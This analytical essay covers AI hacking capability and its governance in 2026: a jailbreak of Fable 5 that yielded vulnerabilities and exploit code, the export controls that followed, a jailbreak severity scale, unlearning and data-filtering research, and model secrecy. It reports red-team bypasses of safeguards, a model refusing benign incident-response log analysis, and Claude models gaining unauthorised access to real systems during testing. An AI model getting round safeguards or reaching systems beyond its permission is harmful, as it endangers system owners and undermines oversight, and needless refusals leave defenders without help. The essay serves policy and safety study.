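People drew different lessons from this. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines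 before an attack.

The cautious reading fits the evidence better. Hugging Face needed help reading logs, and Anthropic's categories list log analysis and incident response as benign. The block was therefore a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, and it is weak evidence about whether the public should be able to get exploits from the same model.

The developers responded mainly by offering defenders access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its private model-evaluation programme, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Anthropic retuned its classifiers for Fable 5.1 so they would interrupt incident response less often, and since October it has let defenders apply for its Defense Access tier.

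However, Anthropic's two-day target for deciding on those applications is too slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Defenders therefore need approval in advance. Even approved users may run into some blocks, so an open-weight model on their own computers remains a sensible backup.

### The June export controls

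The US government's order to cut off foreign nationals came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon's researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and made it identify several vulnerabilities. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the case the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds.

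The government's fear of jailbreaks is understandable. The two models share their weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic called the strongest hacking model in the world. An official who learned of one successful bypass could reasonably wonder whether there were more serious ones.

Anthropic replied the same evening that it knew of only a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason would set a standard no developer could meet, because no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

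Anthropic's later tests supported this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5, as did Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, which might also work on harder tasks the researchers had not tried. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company was judging its own product.

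The order was a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the order would not have stopped Americans if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

### The repair and the return

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic expected responses in the remaining cases to contain too little detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

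Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. The government had lifted the controls the day before. Bove described the outcome as a fragile truce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Two months later, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. The model was also allowed to write inputs that demonstrate such flaws, but not working exploits. So by September, Anthropic's rules probably allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce in June, even though Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. This suggests that the June repair did more to restore confidence in the safeguards than to keep a dangerous ability from attackers.

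### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to say how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Results that speed up even experts |
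| Breadth | For how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One technique that works for many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if a repair is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

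Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero for capability gain. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new and would also score CJS-0. With a shared scale, the government could have disputed a specific score in June instead of arguing about whether the bypass was "narrow". But scoring takes time, and officials may have to act before anyone knows how many other tasks a technique works on. The company that drafted the scale also had an interest in showing that the June bypass was minor, so outside testers should be able to assign scores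 too.

Another weakness of the scale is that it measures capability gain against existing tools. If open-weight models become better at hacking, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though attackers can do more harm. This is reasonable for deciding which safeguard to repair first, but the score would be a misleading measure of how safe the public is.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

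### Planning a withdrawal in advance

Researchers had considered how to restrict or withdraw a released model well before 2026. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) assumed that tests before release would miss some dangers, and expected users to find ways to make a model more capable after release. They proposed that developers prepare five kinds of restriction, which they could combine to suit the danger.

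| Restriction | How a developer might use it against hacking |
|---|---|
| On users | Ban an attacker's account or admit only vetted organisations |
| On frequency | Limit requests per hour to slow a large search for flaws |
| On abilities or features | Filter exploit code out of the model's answers |
| On uses | Forbid work on power grids or hospital systems |
| Shutdown | Take the model offline for everyone |

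The plan has four stages. First, the developer prepares by deciding what would trigger each restriction and who may order it, and by arranging alternatives for customers who depend on the model. It then monitors how people use the model. If something goes wrong, it imposes the restriction and informs customers and the authorities. Finally, it repairs the model, restores service and studies what happened.

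O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests users may send per hour, and some users build AI agents that help destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, but exempts emergency services and other critical customers it has approved in advance. It helps other customers with critical needs switch to another system.

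Anthropic had some of this in place in June. It could switch off both models within hours, and customers could still use Opus 4.8. But it could not restrict users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone to comply with an order aimed at only some users. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find every call to the model and reroute or disable it. Greenberg Traurig advised them to prepare for similar controls on other models.

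O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so that customers can plan for it. They also warn that withdrawing a model can lose the developer money and damage its reputation, and may benefit less careful rivals. A developer is more likely to act early if it can choose something milder than a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures work for models with open weights.

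### What a safeguard patch can do

A safeguard patch is fast because the developer installs it once, on its own servers, and it immediately applies to everyone who uses the model there. A software fix, by contrast, protects only the customers who install it. Anthropic trained and tested its June classifier in less than three weeks while negotiating with the government. If the patch blocks too much legitimate work, the developer can easily loosen it without building a new model, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards in August.

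Unlike a software fix, which removes a flaw, a safeguard patch only makes the model's hacking ability harder to reach. It may also stop only the techniques the developer knows about. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws out of Fable 5.1. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. Anthropic has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

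Blocking dangerous requests leaves the hacking skill in the model's weights, where anyone who runs the model without its safeguards can use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment left them connected to the internet. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without safeguards. To protect against theft, the developer would have to remove the skill from the model.

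## Retraining to remove the skill

Retraining aims to remove the hacking skill from the model's weights, so that no one can get at it by jailbreaking the model or stealing the weights. The least thorough method is unlearning, in which the developer trains the finished model a little further until it does badly at hacking. A more thorough method is to then distil the unlearned model, which means training a new model to imitate it. The most thorough is to repeat the main training without the material that taught the skill.

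| | Unlearning | Distillation | Filtered main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The finished model, some hacking text and some harmless text | The unlearned model, a blank or partly scrambled copy, and a lot of ordinary text | The original training data and a filter |
| What training optimises | Bad results on hacking text, unchanged results on the rest | Agreement between the new model's predictions and the unlearned model's | Ordinary prediction of the text that is left |
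| What comes out | The same model with slightly different weights | A new model that imitates the unlearned one | A new model that never saw the hacking text |
| Computing needed | A tiny share of main training | 60–80% of main training, in small experiments | All of main training, plus under 1% for the filter |
| Likely time for a large model | Days | Weeks to months | Months |

The two deeper methods take long enough to count as delays. If main training took 90 days, distillation using 60–80% as much compute would take 54 to 72 days, and the developer would then have to repeat much of the fine-tuning and safety testing. In the repair model used above, 45–55% of the original software flaws would still be unfixed when distillation ended at the faster repair rate, and 90–93% at the slower one.

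### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The hacking questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about the target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. Many are about finding a flaw and building an exploit, and some are about well-known attack tools. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks useful knowledge, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out an attack.

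Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method called CUT, which changes a model's internal activations. Training minimises

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖² over hacking texts *x*,

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(y) − M_old(y)‖² over harmless texts *y*.

M_old(x) is the activations of an untouched copy of the model at one chosen layer, and M_new(x) is those of the copy being trained. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two sets of activations. The direction *h* points from expert to novice. To find it, the researchers told the untouched copy that it was a novice at, for example, penetration testing, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The number *c* sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets how heavily to penalise changes on harmless text.

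When training begins, the two copies are identical, so L_retain is zero and L_forget is c²‖h‖² for each direction used. Training reduces L_forget by moving the activations on hacking text towards the novice's. If this also changes the activations on harmless text, L_retain rises, and training moves them back towards their original values. Li and colleagues took their hacking text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and their harmless text from Wikipedia. They changed only three layers of the network, which limited the computation needed.

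| Score | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP hacking questions | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| WMDP biology questions | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

After retraining, both models scored close to chance on hacking questions, but they had started only about 20 points above it. The experiment removed a little textbook knowledge from models that already could not write a browser exploit. It also removed too much, because Zephyr-7B lost introductory computer security knowledge that defenders need too, though it kept its college-level computer science.

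The method seemed to withstand jailbreaks. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer a forbidden question in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and seven hours. However, Li and colleagues tried this on just one question from each subject, and the attack did not change the model's weights, as someone who stole the model could.

### What brief further training brings back

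*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157, because a model tested on the facts it was retrained on could just be learning them again. If unlearning had erased the 157, retraining on the others could not have brought them back.

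Further training after unlearning brought back most of the removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested three kinds of unlearning, including RMU, the successor to CUT, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For knowledge from main training, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

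The 88% recovery figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing, which would count as 42% recovery. Even so, 88% is far above what guessing alone could explain.

Deeb and Roger used a trimmed version of WMDP, partly because some of its questions test skills rather than facts. Training a model on some skill questions can improve its answers to others, which would have spoiled their test. The same effect is a problem for developers trying to remove hacking ability, because an attacker who retrains a model on a few exploits may improve its performance on many others, even if unlearning did erase something.

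### Distilling the model into a new one

A model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly, as Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model until its predictions matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. When they retrained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it, so its weights still held something useful that didn't show in its behaviour.

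A new model with random weights did not have this problem. Lee and colleagues trained one to match the oracle's predictions, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. At each step this kind of training minimises

Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to *w* as the next token, q(w) is the new model's probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. The sum is zero when the two models agree.

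Real developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. The new models again relearned the removed skill more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU produced a teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distilling it worked less well.

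To save computing, the new model can start from a damaged copy of the unlearned one instead of from nothing:

θ_start = (1 − m) · θ_unlearned + m · s · N.

Here θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, *s* is the size of the noise and *m* is the degree of damage, from 0 to 1. Heavier damage takes longer to repair but makes the lost skill harder to bring back. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing as that model. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

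The benefit was already noticeable at *m* = 0.2 for Korean, but became meaningful only at about 0.55 for multiplication and division. This may be because multiplication has more in common with addition than Korean has with English. If so, removing hacking ability, which has much in common with programming, could require such heavy damage that the developer would save little compared with starting again.

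Lee and colleagues also tried the method on the WMDP questions with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It slowed the relearning of both biology and hacking, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data, and they expected a developer with more computing power to lose less general knowledge.

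### Filtering the data before main training

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to see how well this works for biological threats. Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms and passed those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. The stricter version removed all the rest, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspicious documents from the last phase of training and kept many of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

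The filtered models scored low on the biology questions and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards added after main training had mostly failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models' resistance to 300 million tokens of retraining is the strongest in any of these experiments, but that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens on which each model trained. A government that had stolen a valuable model could afford much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who both retrained a model and supplied it with documents. This weakness matters a great deal for hacking, since a model that works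 on software can normally read the code and often has internet access too.

A filter for hacking would also be harder to write. Programmers use public bug reports, software fixes and security advisories to learn how to avoid mistakes, but attackers can use them to learn where to look for weaknesses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that when labels are imperfect, the developer must either leave some dangerous text in or throw some useful text out.

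### Confining a skill to removable parts

Researchers have tried to avoid this choice by letting the model learn from the dangerous text, but only in a part of the network that they can delete. In ordinary training, any example can adjust any weight. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these adjustments so that what the model learns from a given kind of text collects in one part of the network. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that this works better than a filter when dangerous text is mislabelled as safe, and lets a developer give different users different abilities.

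In the largest test that includes hacking, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, July 2026) added four small modules to every layer of an 800-million-parameter model. One was for cybersecurity, and the others were for virology, nuclear physics and specialised code. During training on cybersecurity text, the model used both its general weights and the cybersecurity module to make predictions, but the training mostly changed the module. Deleting the module afterwards reduced the model's cybersecurity ability nearly as much as leaving that text out of training would have.

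Each of the four modules can be on or off, so a single training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A developer could keep the cybersecurity module for vetted defenders and remove it for everyone else. Producing the same 16 versions by data filtering would take 16 training runs.

Roland and colleagues then retrained the models on the removed material, as an attacker would. Models with deleted modules resisted relearning about as well as filtered models did, while a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered almost completely. In a separate test, the researchers removed the labels from half the data. The modules did better than filtering because unlabelled dangerous text still tended to collect in the right module.

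The method worked on models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, though the tests across sizes covered virology, not hacking. The gap between a full model and one without its module grew with size, but larger models without the module were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out tasks, and had not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant.

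Anthropic took part in the research but has not used the method in any Claude model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company is not sure it ever will, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

### Can hacking be separated from programming?

Most of the encouraging results concern biology, which may be the easier case. Making a dangerous virus requires many specific facts about organisms and laboratory methods, and a model can lose those facts and still write good software. Hacking also requires some specific facts, such as how to get round a certain browser's defences, but most of the work is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked. To repair a program that mishandles an overlong input, a programmer has to work out where the extra data goes. Somebody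 writing an exploit does the same analysis and then works out what an attacker could overwrite.

Several small experiments in 2026 nevertheless found some separation between hacking ability and general knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to do badly on offensive hacking questions while still answering general computing questions. The model's offensive score fell a great deal, with little loss on the general questions. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported that its method, tested on models of up to 34 billion parameters, produced lower scores than RMU on the WMDP hacking questions and slightly better general knowledge. These experiments used question-and-answer tests, which *K-Bench* (2026) warns may not reveal what knowledge remains in a model.

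*UNBIND* (2026) is more relevant to programming. Its method cut the reproduction of particular pieces of memorised code by at least 97%, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and six fewer on another. But stopping a model from reproducing a known program is much easier than stopping it from writing a new exploit. The method also works while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not hinder someone who stole them.

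The evidence from large models is less encouraging. Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, ITPro reported. It released the model nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 64.3%, nearly 10% higher than Opus 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026).

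Programming improved while the score on CyberGym, one measure of hacking, stayed about the same, as we would expect if the attempt to limit hacking ability had worked. But Anthropic published no scores for an Opus 4.7 trained without that attempt, so outsiders can't tell how much it achieved. CyberGym also measures a skill that defenders want, and a model that does worse on it may be worse at checking bug reports.

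Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it was more capable in general. Anthropic's July system card gives the results with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: share of targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
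| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. That is close to the balance a developer would want in a public model, and it suggests that the two skills do not improve at exactly the same rate. However, the gap may have little to do with leaving hacking tasks out of training. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, so Opus 5 may just be a smaller model. It also wrote about 50 times as many complete exploits for Chrome's engine as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had avoided hacking tasks when training both. Leaving them out seems at best to have slowed the growth of the skill.

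A model can also do damage without writing exploits for new flaws. The AI Security Institute found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 in simulated company networks, where attackers can use old software, reused passwords and configuration mistakes. Opus 5 finished one of these networks, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model. If a developer removed only a model's ability to write exploits, the model could still break into poorly run networks.

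Removing only exploit writing remains the most attractive goal, because defenders could still use the model to find and repair flaws. To test this properly, researchers would make a strong model unlearn exploit writing, let an attacker retrain it, and then measure how well it finds, repairs and exploits flaws. None of the 2026 unlearning experiments described above did this. Even complete success would have a drawback, because defenders use exploits too.

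### No known case with a flagship model

No developer is publicly known to have retrained a flagship model to remove hacking skill. Fable 5 is the "same underlying model" as Mythos 5, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI relied on refusals and filters for Astra. Opus 4.7 comes closest, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic tried to remove the skill while training it, not after finding a danger in a finished model.

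The developers have not explained this choice in detail, but their reasons are probably commercial and practical. Programming is one of the main things their customers pay for, so a method that damages it would lose them revenue even if it were quick. Vetted defenders want the hacking skill, so a developer that removed it would have to keep a second model for them. Classifiers are also quicker to build and easier to adjust than a retrained model.

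### When retraining is worth the cost

Retraining is easiest to justify before a developer publishes open weights, because every other safeguard disappears once people can alter the model. Shallow unlearning would be nearly useless, since anyone could reverse it with a little more training. The developer would need distillation or filtered training. It would then have to attack the resulting model as hard as it could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hacking is unusually easy to practise, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Someone who downloads a strong programming model could train it on thousands of hacking puzzles without an expert to grade the answers. If the model learns quickly from such puzzles, the safe course is to keep the weights private.

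The developer has to pay for the next model's main training anyway, so filtering the data adds little cost. The developer can leave out exploit code and detailed attack guides, and avoid rewarding the model for breaking into systems during fine-tuning. Opus 5 suggests that such measures will not keep hacking ability low for long in a model that keeps improving at programming. They may still delay it, and even a few months matter if software makers use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Removable modules would suit a company that already sorts its users into tiers, if they are shown to work in a large model.

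Retraining protects a developer against theft only if the original model is gone. If the developer keeps the unrestricted weights for vetted defenders, a thief would take those instead. The developer could delete the original and lose its best tool for finding flaws, or store it on a few isolated machines and let staff use the weaker version for everyday work. Keeping the hacking skill in a separate module would make this easier, because a thief who stole the main weights without the module would have to rebuild the skill.

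Unlearning could still add protection against jailbreaks when the developer runs the finished model on its own servers, because ordinary users cannot retrain the weights. But it would have to beat a good classifier to be worth using, and a classifier does not make the model worse at programming.

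## Keeping the model secret

A developer that cannot release a model safely and doesn't want to retrain it can keep the model to itself and tell the public nothing. This takes less work at first, because the developer doesn't need safeguards for public users or a programme for defenders. It also avoids public argument about the decision, since nobody outside the developer knows about it.

### Four kinds of secrecy

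"Keeping a model secret" can mean four different things, which leave different dangers in place.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model internally without announcing it | Misuse by the public; rivals and thieves learning that the model exists | Accidents, misuse by staff and theft; defenders get no warning |
| Telling only the government | The same, and officials can prepare important systems | Leaks, and officials who want the model for their own hacking; most defenders get no warning |
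| Storing the weights unused | Accidents and misuse by staff | Theft of the weights |
| Deleting the weights | Theft and any later use of this model | Rivals who build a similar one |

A developer can combine these arrangements. It can also announce a model and still lock it away, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

Internal use is the most tempting of the four options because the company keeps most of the benefits. Its staff can use the model to write code, do research and look for flaws in the company's own network. But the model is still running, often with access to valuable systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can do harm before it has any customers, so a test just before release may come too late.

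Telling the government has become easier. According to the news site Forkast, the executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE to coordinate AI-driven scanning for flaws. The Treasury leads it, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. A developer could presumably report its model's findings there without telling the public about the model. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so some officials who learned of a flaw would have a reason to leave it unfixed.

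### The case for silence

If a company announces such a model, rivals learn what is possible and thieves learn whose weights are worth stealing. A rival that is unsure whether more training would produce a model that writes browser exploits can invest with more confidence once it knows another company has one.

The best framework for deciding whether to keep a model secret comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. For attackers, much depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves (the "Goldilocks zone"). For defenders, it matters whether they already knew of the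 danger, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Secrecy is clearly the better choice in some fields. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help others defend against one. In software, disclosure is usually better, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that their own field resembles software. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and a software update can't change those habits.

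By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the case for telling people about a model that can hack is stronger than for most dangerous AI research, because the model attacks software, which can often be updated. The case is weaker for equipment that owners rarely update. They describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and owners could fully fix the problem only by replacing the whole system of locks. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment is in a similar position.

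The risk also depends on what the developer publishes. Someone with the weights can run the model at once, and someone with the details of an unfixed flaw can start on an exploit. Announcing only that such a model exists gives an ordinary criminal almost nothing to use. It mostly helps rival developers, who have the computers and staff to build such a model but may not have known that it was worth the money.

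The events of 2026 suggest that announcing Mythos Preview helped rivals only modestly. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on some tests within a month of the announcement. Training a model of that size takes months, so OpenAI must have done most of the work beforehand. The announcement may have influenced later models such as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI was already working toward models like it.

Publishing flaws has also done less visible harm than one might fear. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. But the typical time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80, and attackers used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day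 of disclosure. Publication seems fairly safe when a fix is ready and users install it quickly, and most of these flaws became public under those conditions.

### The case against silence

Defenders who don't know about a dangerous model work at their usual speed. They may leave a minor-looking flaw until next year because an expert would need several weeks to turn it into an attack, unaware that a model can now do it overnight. A warning would help them even if the developer shared neither the model nor its findings. They could install fixes sooner, disconnect old machines and stop counting on attacks to take a lot of work.

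Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a useful test for a developer tempted to consider only its own case. If every developer kept quiet about its models' hacking ability, most defenders would first learn of it from an attack.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the developer's judgement. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, argued in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Companies have strong reasons to keep a model internal, since it can speed up their research without competitors or regulators knowing about it. Apollo worried mainly that a badly behaved model could help build its successors, and that a small group could gain great power unnoticed. It found almost no rules on internal use at the time. Laws in California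 and New York now cover internal use, but they mostly require confidential reports, so the public may still know nothing.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the argument about power more bluntly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. In April 2025, he guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after developing it. If they hide a much more powerful system, he argued, a few dozen people will judge whether it is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.

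Kokotajlo doesn't think telling the White House solves this. A president who hears about a secret project from a worried employee might shut it down. But if the company has already told him about the project and asked for help against foreign spies, he is more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The government then protects the secret instead of acting as a check on the company.

He once believed that openness would set off a race that the least careful company would win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from Congress, but the Soviet Union still found out about it.

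The argument that rivals may already know about the model through spying applies better to foreign governments than to American competitors, which presumably spy on each other less. Published test scores could show those competitors which line of research to follow and help them persuade investors to pay for it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much time an announcement would save rivals. Warning defenders is almost certainly worth it if rivals gain two weeks. But if they gain six months, silence could allow more time for repairs than the warning would, provided that the developer uses that time to get software fixed.

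Kokotajlo was writing about AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work. A model that excels only at hacking gives its owner less power, but still a significant amount. The only company with such a model could use it to read its competitors' plans or a regulator's email. No developer is publicly known to have done this, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Some of his remedies suit hacking better than others. He proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores once their models pass certain levels, and publish a safety case that employees may criticise openly. Both would work well for hacking. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use. If they leaked at the rate assumed above for vetted defenders, one in 2,000 users per year, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be over 99%.

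### How the US government decides about zero-days

Governments have long faced the same choice over individual flaws. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who will fix it, or keep it for breaking into foreign computers. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice together in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests at stake. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk for security researchers, listed four groups of them:

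- defence, since the flaw may also expose the country's own computers;
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, which may need the flaw to get into a target's systems;
- commerce, since customers may desert a company whose government knew its product was unsafe;
- international partnerships, since allies often use the same software.

Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, officials who decide to keep a flaw must reconsider the decision every year.

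Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argue that such a panel is poorly equipped to settle these questions because they are so technical. Even so, a developer with a secret model would do better to copy the idea than to keep to its usual practice, because the people who decide inside a company usually all work for the side that profits from the model. A panel member who represented only the owners of vulnerable software would at least present the other case. The panel would have to meet far more often than once a year, because rivals can catch up within months.

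### How often two people find the same flaw

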